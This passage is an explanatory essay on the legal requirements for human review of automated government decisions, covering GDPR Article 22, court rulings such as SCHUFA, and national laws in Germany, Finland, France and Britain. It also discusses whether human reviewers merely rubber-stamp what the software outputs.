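# Human review of automated government decisions: what the law requires and whether reviewers rubber-stamp

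## What is human review of an automated government decision, and what is it for?

Human review of an automated government decision is a legally required check, by a person, of a decision that software made or recommended about an individual. The check can come before or after the decision takes effect. Governments use such software to calculate benefits, select tax returns for closer examination, advise judges on whom to release before trial, and help child-welfare staff choose which families to investigate. The European Union, Britain, Canada, the United States and many other places have rules that call for a person somewhere in the process. The rules differ on when the person comes in, what the person must do, and what follows if the person simply agrees with the software.

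### How an automated decision about a person is made

A benefits agency holds what claimants have told it about their income and household, and it receives records from other sources, such as employers' payroll returns. Software then applies a rule or a model to these data. A rule is an instruction that people write in advance, such as to cut the payment by a set amount if monthly earnings pass a certain level. A model is a statistical formula that a developer fitted to past cases. It produces a score, such as the estimated likelihood that a claim contains an overpayment. The agency usually picks a cut-off, and the system flags every claim that scores above it. Either an official or the system itself then acts on the flag. The claimant gets a notice, which should give the reason and the deadline for objecting, and can then appeal to the agency and later to a tribunal or court.

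Mistakes can occur at any of these points. A payroll record may belong to someone with the same name, the rule may misstate the statute, or the cut-off may be so low that most flags are false. The official at the end of the process often sees only the flag, not the record, rule or cut-off behind it.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency's system marks a claimant as probably overpaid, an officer clicks "confirm" after two minutes, and payment stops. The officer formally made the decision, but whether they reviewed it depends on what they could see on the screen, whether they knew why the system had flagged the claimant, and whether they could realistically have chosen anything other than "confirm".

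*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on why policymakers put people into automated processes, describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that could accuse people of fraud without human review. The system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their tax refunds and wages. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. The percentages do not come from an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so the gap is a poor measure of what reviewers added. However, false accusations were still common when a person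 was involved.

### Where the law places a person

Lawmakers can require human involvement in three ways. They can require an official to decide each case before the system's output affects the claimant. They can let the decision take effect at once and give the claimant a right to have a person review it afterwards. Or they can appoint someone to supervise the system as a whole, who receives figures on its errors and can suspend it. A single agency may well use all three.

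Each arrangement puts the burden on different people. Approval in advance takes staff time on every case, including the many where the software is right, so an agency always has a reason to keep each approval short. Review on request takes less staff time because the claimant has to start it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask, and that those who do ask have already suffered the harm. In the example, the rent falls due while the payment is stopped. A supervisor of the whole system never meets the claimant but may notice that the software mostly flags seasonal workers, for example, a pattern that an officer reviewing one file could hardly see.

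Software is decision support when it only scores, sorts, summarises or recommends, and an official formally makes the decision. According to Green, public agencies already work this way in most high-stakes fields, including criminal justice and child welfare. A solely automated decision, by contrast, is one that an agency reaches without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement implies a reviewer who has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and who actually considers the case.

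Rubber-stamping lies between the two. It means approving the system's output without an assessment that could have led to a different result. The officer's two-minute review was not necessarily rubber-stamping, since two minutes may be enough to see that the payroll record belongs to another person. But even an hour-long review would be rubber-stamping if the officer's manager forbids refusals.

Rubber-stamping has several causes, including workload and fear of blame. The cause psychologists have studied most is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Green describes two types of error that result. Errors of commission occur when people act on wrong advice, for example if the officer stops a correct payment on the system's advice. Errors of omission occur when people fail to act because the system gave no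 alert, for example if the officer never looks at claims that weren't flagged.

The figure agencies most often have available is the override rate, the share of system outputs that reviewers change, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claimants, 100 of them wrongly, and officers reverse 20 of the flags, an override rate of 2%. If all 20 flags were wrong, the officers caught a fifth of the errors, but if all 20 were correct, they caught none and added 20 of their own. Both an idle reviewer and a diligent reviewer of a very accurate system would also be expected to have a low override rate.

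### What the reviewer is supposed to achieve

Policymakers rarely say what they want the human reviewer to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price find nine roles in the rules and proposals they discuss, including correcting errors, stopping a system in an emergency, preserving jobs and serving as proof that something was done. The officer in the example fills that last role just by clicking. Most of the argument about reviewing government decisions concerns four purposes, which require rather different kinds of reviewer.

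The most familiar purpose of human review is to correct errors, which involves several tasks. To catch a factual mistake, a reviewer needs access to the underlying records and enough time to read them. To fit a general rule to unusual circumstances, such as a claimant whose "income" was a one-off repayment of a debt, the reviewer needs legal discretion to depart from the rule. To correct bias, where a system is accurate on its data but reproduces an unfair pattern, the reviewer needs to be able to compare many cases. One officer with one file therefore cannot do all three tasks.

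A separate aim of human review is to give the individual a hearing. Many European lawyers hold that deciding something important about people from their data alone treats them as objects. Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish a strong version of this view, in which the mere presence of a human makes the decision more humane, from a weaker one, in which the human matters because they let the person concerned add context or contest the result. The weaker version is easier to defend. It requires a reviewer who listens and gives the real reasons for the decision, and skill with statistics hardly matters. If the reviewer cannot find out why the system flagged the case, any explanation is made up afterwards, though it may still persuade people. The article cites a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, so involving a human could raise confidence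 in a decision without improving it.

Another purpose of human review is to make someone answerable for the decision. This requires an official who controls the outcome, since blaming someone who could not have acted otherwise deters nobody. *Humans in the Loop* illustrates the danger with the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because a new navigation system displayed that information in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. The equivalent in a benefits agency would be disciplining an officer for a bad cut-off that someone else chose.

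The remaining purpose is to limit power. If a government needs an official's agreement to stop each payment, it can stop payments only as fast as officials will agree to. The nearest role on the list of nine is friction, or slowing automated decisions down. This purpose depends on reviewers being free to refuse and safe from punishment when they do. A reviewer who is excellent at correcting errors but always carries out lawful orders does little to limit power, while an obstinate one may do a good deal even if the agency's decisions become less accurate as a result. How accurate reviewers are therefore doesn't by itself decide whether a review rule is worth having.

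### From the French law of 1978 to the 1995 directive

The legal idea comes from France. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to a scandal over SAFARI, a planned government database that would have linked all the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. A 1976 government bill would have barred courts and public authorities from making decisions that appraised human behaviour based only on automated processing. The act that Parliament passed in 1978 extended this rule to private bodies and, for courts, dropped the word "only". Judges therefore could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all, even if they used it only as decision support. The parliamentary report behind the act acknowledged that human decisions are fallible. Its main concern was a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer",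 and it focused more on future systems than on any that France then had.

The European Commission's 1990 proposal for a data protection directive followed the French text closely. The Commission argued for limiting the power of institutions, because if they decided solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow", the person would lose any capacity to influence their decisions. In 1992 it added a concern about what amounts to automation bias. It warned that the output of sophisticated software looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

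Article 15 of the directive, which the EU adopted in 1995, did little about that worry. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects if these rested *solely* on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided there were safeguards such as a chance to put one's point of view. Read literally, the article did not cover a decision that involved an official, even one who deferred too readily to the software. It was also rarely enforced, according to a report on automated decision-making by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), until the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and carried the right over into its Article 22.

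### Green's survey of 41 policies

By the early 2020s similar provisions had spread well beyond Europe, and Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, studied what they had in common. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and read academic and press coverage of AI regulation. He also gathered manuals, policies and court cases on two contested types of American risk tools. These were the risk assessments used by courts and prisons, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates for child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. He collected 41 documents in total, made up of 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents on the risk tools. He read each one for its central principle about the human role and for any mechanism it proposed, and based his categories on the wording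 he found.

| Approach | Documents | Make-up | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All laws or bills | GDPR; laws in Kenya, Brazil and South Africa |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance documents, 10 on risk tools | Canada's directive; the developer's manual for COMPAS, a score of the risk that a defendant will be rearrested |
| Ask for "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 guidance documents | Washington State's law on facial recognition; guidance from the UK Information Commissioner |

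Twelve of the laws and bills in the top row also give people an explicit right to have a human reconsider a solely automated decision. These counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is worldwide, because Green did not attempt a census, and ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern tools that he chose for being controversial. His definition of human oversight covers only human judgement on specific predictions or decisions, so his criticism does not extend to public task forces or other ways of governing a system as a whole.

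That criticism has two parts. The first is that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Read literally, a ban on solely automated decisions lets agencies comply by adding a nominal human reviewer, and gives them a reason to do so. Giving reviewers discretion to reject the system's outputs fails, in Green's reading of the research, because people are bad at telling which ones to reject. The policies that ask for meaningful input never define it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, but Green finds that each of these either does not improve decisions or is very hard to achieve. He does report a contrary result from Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

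An agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This is a serious problem for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because nobody can look up the answer when the decision is made. It is less serious in the benefits case, where an officer can phone an employer to find out whether it paid a claimant in March. The officer does not need to predict better than the model to do this, and mainly needs time and permission to check.

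Green also argues that requiring human review legitimises flawed systems. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if the court doubted the tool's quality, it should have barred judges from using it. He also describes how blame shifts to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

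These cases show that officials and vendors use the human reviewer as a defence, but not that governments adopt more bad systems because review rules exist. Showing that would require a comparison with places that have no such rules, which Green does not offer. Still, this half of his thesis does not depend entirely on the first. He argues that even a perfect reviewer would leave the leaders who chose the system less exposed to criticism, and would not address objections to facial recognition or predictive policing that are not about error. He therefore proposes that agencies be required to justify a system publicly, with evidence that their staff can oversee it, before using it.

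## When does GDPR Article 22 require a human, and what counts as one?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to public authorities as well as companies, though a separate directive with its own version of the rule covers police and prosecutors. An organisation can comply by having a person play a real part in the decision, which takes the decision outside the article. Otherwise, it can leave the decision to software only on one of three permitted grounds, and it must give people safeguards, which normally include a human reviewer on request.

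### The conditions for Article 22 to apply

Article 22 applies only to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect.

When an officer clicks "confirm" and the claimant's payment stops, the decision is easy to identify. It is less clear whether the system's earlier flag is itself a decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a version of that question in 2023.

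Automated processing includes much more than AI. The 1995 directive covered only processing meant to evaluate a person, whereas the GDPR treats such evaluation, or profiling, as just one example of automated processing. Article 22 can therefore apply to a fixed rule that cuts a payment whenever monthly earnings pass a certain level, as well as to a statistical model of fraud risk.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, explained which effects count in its guidelines on automated decisions, published in 2017 and revised in 2018. One of its examples of a legal effect is the denial of a benefit that the law grants, such as child or housing benefit, so stopping a claimant's payment qualifies. An effect is similarly significant if, for instance, it lasts a long time or shuts someone out of credit, work, education or health care. Selection for an investigation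 is harder to classify because it changes nobody's entitlement, but an investigation that holds up a payment for months could well have a significant effect.

The Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition, although the phrase "right not to be subject" sounds as if people must object first. The Court of Justice agreed in 2023 that the prohibition applies without anyone invoking it. An agency that makes a solely automated decision without a permitted ground therefore breaks the law even if the claimant never complains. This matters because, as Green pointed out about review on request, many people don't know enough to ask.

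### The three exceptions and their safeguards

An organisation may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Governments can rarely use two of these exceptions, contract and consent. A benefits claimant has no contract with the agency. Consent is valid only if freely given, which the GDPR's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it) say is unlikely where there is a clear imbalance between a person and a public authority. Someone who needs the payment for rent can hardly refuse. The remaining exception is a law that authorises the decision, and the recitals mention preventing fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose for such a law. Several countries have passed such laws, as the next section describes.

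The safeguards depend on which exception applies. For contracts and consent, Article 22 requires the controller, meaning the body that decides why and how to process the data, to let people at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For an authorising law, the article requires only that the law lay down "suitable measures". Read literally, that wording would allow a parliament to let an agency stop benefits automatically without guaranteeing claimants a human reviewer. The article's best-known safeguard would then be missing where governments need the exception most.

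The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in 2023. It read the provision together with the recitals and held that the measures in an authorising law must include at least the same rights to human intervention, to a hearing and to contest the decision. They must also include steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A claimant whose payment stops automatically should therefore be able to get a person to look at the case, but only on request and after the payment has stopped.

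A solely automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. An agency that pays disability benefits routinely handles health data, so it would also need a law that meets this stricter standard.

### Why "solely" is the weak point

Green's objection that a nominal reviewer can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions applies to Article 22. A benefits agency without an authorising law can ask the legislature for one, which takes years and invites debate, or it can have an officer confirm each flag. If the officer's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply to the decision.

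The claimant then loses the prohibition, the right to human intervention and the GDPR's guarantee of meaningful information about the logic involved, because all three apply only to solely automated decisions. Other protections remain, including the right to see one's data, the duty to keep data accurate and any appeal national law provides. Still, a claimant whose case gets an empty review may be worse off than one facing an openly automated system, who can at least demand a real reviewer.

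Under the Working Party's guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, but not if a person reviews what is in effect the software's recommendation and considers other factors before deciding. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018.

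This is more precise than most of the policies Green surveyed. An officer whose screen shows only the flag cannot consider "all the relevant data", however careful the officer is, so the agency would have to redesign the screen. The guidelines also tell controllers to record in their risk assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage, which gives regulators a record to inspect.

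The guidelines do not bind courts, and they describe the reviewer's position better than the reviewer's state of mind. An officer may have full authority, open the payroll record, and still agree with the system out of automation bias, yet meet the guidelines on paper. Whether the officer had "actual influence" can only really be judged across many cases, and the agency holds those records.

### Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam court

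Courts have been willing to test claims that staff were involved in a decision. The best-known example concerns a company, Uber, but the same test applies to government agencies. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its systems detected suspicious patterns. The drivers asked for an explanation, and their right to one depended partly on whether the decisions were solely automated. Uber replied that a specialised team investigated such signals and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

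A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The effect was also significant, because drivers who lost access to the app lost their income from it.

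Two parts of this reasoning also apply to government decisions. First, Uber had to prove that the review was real. Claimants cannot know what an officer looked at, so a rule that made them prove that a review was not real would protect almost nobody. Second, the court gave weight to whether anyone had heard the drivers' side. A reviewer who has only the information the software used has little basis for reaching a different result, and the person affected often knows the missing fact, such as that the payroll record belongs to someone else. Requiring two signatures did not help Uber, since a second reviewer can defer to the system too.

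Companies can face large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. Agencies would need to know how the regulator judged the staff's role, and they can learn little about that from the size of a fine. Public bodies may also face smaller fines or none, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether and how far regulators can fine them.

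### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The Uber ruling concerned the quality of a human review. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice considered how much the decision depended on the software's output.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. After the data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how Article 22 applies to such scores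 (Noguera, *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*).

In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the court gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. To assess the effect on the person, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse almost every consumer who applies with too low a score. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

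The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

The ruling could bring much government decision support under Article 22. Many agencies buy scores from a contractor or receive them from another department. If a fraud unit calculates a risk score and benefits officers stop payments because of it, the score may be the decision, even though an officer formally decides later. However, the judgment concerned contracts and two separate organisations. An agency that both runs the software and employs the officer could argue that the gap the court feared does not arise, since the claimant can put every question to the same body.

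An Austrian case suggests that this argument may fail. Austria's public employment service built a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, but its advisers made the final decision. A lower court accepted that the advisers' role kept the system outside Article 22. Later in December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in light of SCHUFA and sent the case back for findings on how much the estimate guided the advisers.

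The Court of Justice did not define "draws strongly", and it relied on evidence of how often a low score led to a refusal, which is close to an override rate. As the previous section showed, officers who diligently check a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly every time. The Working Party's test would treat their decisions as human because they check the system's output, but the SCHUFA test might treat that output as the decision because they rarely depart from it. The table applies both tests to the benefits case. Its entries are inferences, and the tests give different results in the third row.

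| What the officer does | Token-gesture test | "Draws strongly" test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the software stops the payment | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| Clicks "confirm" after seeing only the flag | Solely automated | The flag is probably the decision |
| Reads the payroll record and is free to refuse, but agrees with almost every flag | Human decision | Uncertain |
| Contacts the employer and the claimant, and often reaches a different result | Human decision | Human decision |

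A sensible way to reconcile the tests would be to ask whether the officers would have departed from the flag if the evidence had contradicted it. An agency could show this with cases in which the officers caught an incorrect flag, but neither the guidelines nor the judgment requires such evidence.

Whether the hypothetical officer's two-minute review counts as human involvement depends on facts the agency controls. If the screen showed only the flag, or the officer had no practical way to refuse, the agency made a solely automated decision. That decision needed an authorising law, and without one the stop was unlawful from the start. If the officer opened the payroll record, checked that the name and month matched, and could have cleared the claimant without asking anyone, the decision was probably human under the Working Party's test.

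### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person can find out

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how the firm had reached that result, it resisted explaining, and a court in Vienna referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

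According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a digest of the year's European data protection rulings, the court ruled that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A mathematical formula is not enough, because hardly anyone could follow it, and neither is a description of every computational step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

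In the benefits case, the agency might explain that it had matched the claimant to a payroll record of a certain amount for March, that this took their income above the limit, and that a record below the limit would have produced no flag. A claimant who never worked for that employer would know at once what to contest, which they could not tell from a notice that read only "our checks indicate an overpayment".

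The firm had also claimed that the information was a trade secret. The court held that a controller who makes this claim must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National law may not automatically exclude access when a trade secret is involved. Agencies that buy their software owe the claimant an explanation of a system whose workings the vendor may not have shared with them. An agency that can't get this information will struggle to comply, and its own reviewers are presumably no better informed.

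The ruling makes the definition of a "solely" automated decision more important. It interprets a right of access that the GDPR guarantees for decisions covered by Article 22, so an agency that successfully claims human involvement can also avoid the duty to provide that access. Newer laws, including the EU's AI Act, grant some rights to an explanation even when a decision is not solely automated.

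### The proposal to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. Two of the amendments concern Article 22.

One proposed change would reword the article to say that solely automated decisions are allowed, but only on the three existing grounds, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this moves away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, described it similarly. The objection has some force, since courts may interpret exceptions to a right more narrowly than conditions for a permission. But a decision that meets none of the grounds would be unlawful under either wording, so the change may have less effect than its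 critics fear.

The other change loosens the contract exception. The Working Party had read "necessary" strictly, so a controller with an effective and less intrusive alternative could not rely on the exception. Under the Commission's text, a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. One argument for this change is that a person can make almost any decision that software makes, given enough time, so under a very strict test the exception would almost never apply. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at EDRi, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depends on it.

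The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first seemed to reject the changes. On 20 February, the Council presidency, which chairs the talks, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi welcomed this early compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22 appeared to be gone.

But the Council of the EU's later *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, contained a recital on Article 22 with the looser contract test. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate dated 22 June, appears to restore the "right not to be subject" while keeping the Commission's point about contracts. Its recital would have a controller choose the less intrusive option when several equally effective *automated* solutions exist. The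 controller would thus compare automated solutions only with each other, not with a human decision. The draft keeps the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

The Council of the EU agreed its final mandate on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The June wording on Article 22 may have changed by then, because the presidency produced further texts on 3 September and 2 October, according to *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), a European Law Blog analysis of the package's AI clause. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports what the mandate does on personal data, AI training, biometric checks and cookies, but does not mention automated decisions.

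The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees, which share responsibility for the file, published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties text. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that Parliament as a whole had not adopted a position when the Council reached its agreement. Final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament does. The current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

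The dispute over contracts matters little to a benefits agency, because its decisions are not based on contracts. It would matter more to a public body that deals with people by contract, such as a municipal landlord. The June draft did not change the ground for decisions authorised by law. It also kept the word "solely" without defining what a person must do for a decision to count as human, so regulators and courts would still have to decide that.

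## What have newer European and British laws added?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets an agency decide by software alone if a law authorises it, and mostly leaves national parliaments to write that law. Germany, Finland and France have set quite different conditions. Britain kept a copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The EU has also added the AI Act, which covers many systems that only advise an official.

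### Germany: automation where the law leaves no choice

Since 2017, German agencies have been able to issue some administrative decisions with no human involvement. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows this only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose what to do, such as whether to waive a repayment. They have a margin of appreciation when the law lets them judge whether a legal requirement is met, with limited review by the courts, as when an examiner grades a paper.

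Legislators rather than agencies therefore choose which procedures software may handle alone, and they have chosen few. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of the country's rules on automated administration, mention motor vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. They also point out that a decision can be hard to automate even when the official has no discretion. For instance, the outcome under a statute may depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". Courts can fully review how an agency applies that phrase, so the agency has no discretion, but software can't work out what the phrase means in a particular case.

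Benefits come under a looser rule, section 31a of the social code's tenth book, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. In the running example, a German agency could probably let software stop the payment when recorded earnings pass the limit. But if the claimant had already written that the payroll record belonged to someone else, the agency would have to consider the letter, which would normally require an official.

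It is less clear how a claimant can get an official's attention before the decision. Under German tax law, a return reaches a person if a risk management system flags it, staff pick it at random, or the taxpayer requests this in a special section of the form. The social code has no equivalent. Since 1976, the general procedural act has also let agencies skip the usual hearing when they issue decisions with automatic help, an exception that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue lawmakers should revisit.

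Breaking section 35a has mild consequences. Most scholars think that an automated decision made without the legal basis it requires is unlawful but not void. They treat the section as a procedural rule, so a court may disregard the breach. Even a person who wins on this point alone may receive the same decision again from an official.

Some German states have copied section 35a into their own laws, but Bavaria dropped the restrictions on discretion in 2022. It instead requires agencies to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings offline, with contact details that people can easily find. These requirements may well help a claimant more than a limit on which decisions agencies can automate, provided that agencies respond when people contact them.

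### Finland: written rules and officials who answer for them

Finland's debate began with who should be liable for automated decisions. The constitution makes each official personally liable for their official acts, but the tax administration and other agencies were already issuing large numbers of decisions that no official had made. The immigration service proposed making only its manager liable. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as formal and artificial, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman objected to a similar arrangement at the tax administration. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) traces the country's general law on automated decisions to these objections.

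The law took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may now automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The software must follow rules that people have written. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it does not use AI that learns from data for such decisions. Mäntylä and colleagues contrast this requirement with German law, where section 35a does not exclude systems that learn from data. However, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities mainly use fixed algorithms.

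Finland's procedural act (Finlex, 2003) also gives people a right to a human reviewer. Unless the software grants what someone asked for, that person must be able to demand a full correction free of charge. With a few exceptions, such as in tax, the authority can't use software to decide that request. The notice must state that the decision was automated. People have 30 days to ask for a correction, and authorities normally may not carry out the decision until it is final, so a claimant could get a review before losing any money. However, the act allows earlier enforcement where another law provides for it or the matter can't wait, so this protection depends on the benefit.

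A companion law on information management, which deals with liability, says authorities must record the rules that the software applies, test the system, monitor the quality of its decisions and name the people responsible for each task. People who do this work without being civil servants face the same criminal liability as officials. If someone enters the wrong earnings limit in the software, the records should show who did it, and the agency would find it harder to blame a junior officer. Finnish Customs selects suitable cases for manual processing from time to time, partly at random, and does not automate sanctions.

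The law still relies largely on the people affected to find mistakes in individual cases. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* criticises this and argues that officials developing automation have overlooked ordinary citizens' perspective. Someone who doesn't understand the notice, or doesn't realise that the income figure is wrong, is unlikely to ask for a correction in time.

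These safeguards also stop applying when an official signs the decision. At PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, software drafts some decisions and an officer checks and finalises them. The agency does not count these as automated decisions under the act. Agencies can still use machine learning to support officers in this way. A Finnish benefits agency could not let a machine-learning fraud model stop a payment, but it could let the model recommend this to an officer. If the officer approved every recommendation unread, machine learning, which is less predictable, would in effect make the decisions without the safeguards that Parliament wrote for simpler technology.

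### France: no self-learning algorithm as the sole basis

France widened its exceptions for automated administrative decisions in 2018, when it adapted its law to the GDPR. A document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, lists the main safeguards. The agency must tell people that an algorithm alone produced the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. It may not use sensitive data, and people keep the usual right to appeal.

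Opposition senators challenged the law before the country's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, which upheld these provisions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* of 12 June 2018. The court relied on the law's requirement that agencies keep control of the algorithm and how it changes. It concluded that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

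An amendment in the Assemblée nationale tied that duty to explanation, specifying that agencies must control the algorithm so that they can explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated their case. Its sponsors wanted to stop agencies from making automatic decisions with systems they no longer control and can't explain, and gave deep learning as an example. The court added that an agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm whose workings it has to keep secret to protect certain legal interests. That rule is stricter than the Court of Justice's later approach in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where a regulator or judge weighs a trade secret against the person's right to know.

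The ban on self-revising algorithms is narrower than it seems, because most statistical models stay the same between updates. A French benefits agency could argue that it controls such a model because it approves every version. It would still have to explain to the claimant in detail why the model produced its result, and with a complex model this may be harder than showing control.

As in Finland, the strict rules cover only decisions made without an official. According to a report on the French government site Vie publique, courts and academics have questioned what the human contributes when an agency describes a decision as "partially automated".

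### The rule for police

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers police and prosecutors. Article 11 bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions. The authorising law must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 has no exception for consent or contracts. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

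The directive guarantees less than Article 22 does. The rights to express one's view and contest the decision appear only in its introductory recitals, not in its binding text. Because it is a directive, each country must also write it into national law before it has full effect.

If the benefits agency handed the claimant's file to prosecutors, Article 22 could cover the stopped payment while the directive covered a criminal investigation based on the same flag. Most police software produces leads for officers instead of decisions. Hesse, for example, has a law that lets its police search and combine data on platforms from the American company Palantir. When an officer acts on the result, Article 11 does not cover the decision, at least if the officer plays a real part in it. The Court of Justice could apply its SCHUFA reasoning here too, but that ruling concerned the GDPR and a credit score.

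### Britain: from prohibition to permission

Britain has changed the basic rule the most. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, with minimal notice according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. They do not apply to earlier decisions.

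Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. European regulators had already said that token involvement does not count, but only in guidelines. Britain has now put this rule in statute, so a court can enforce it directly against an agency.

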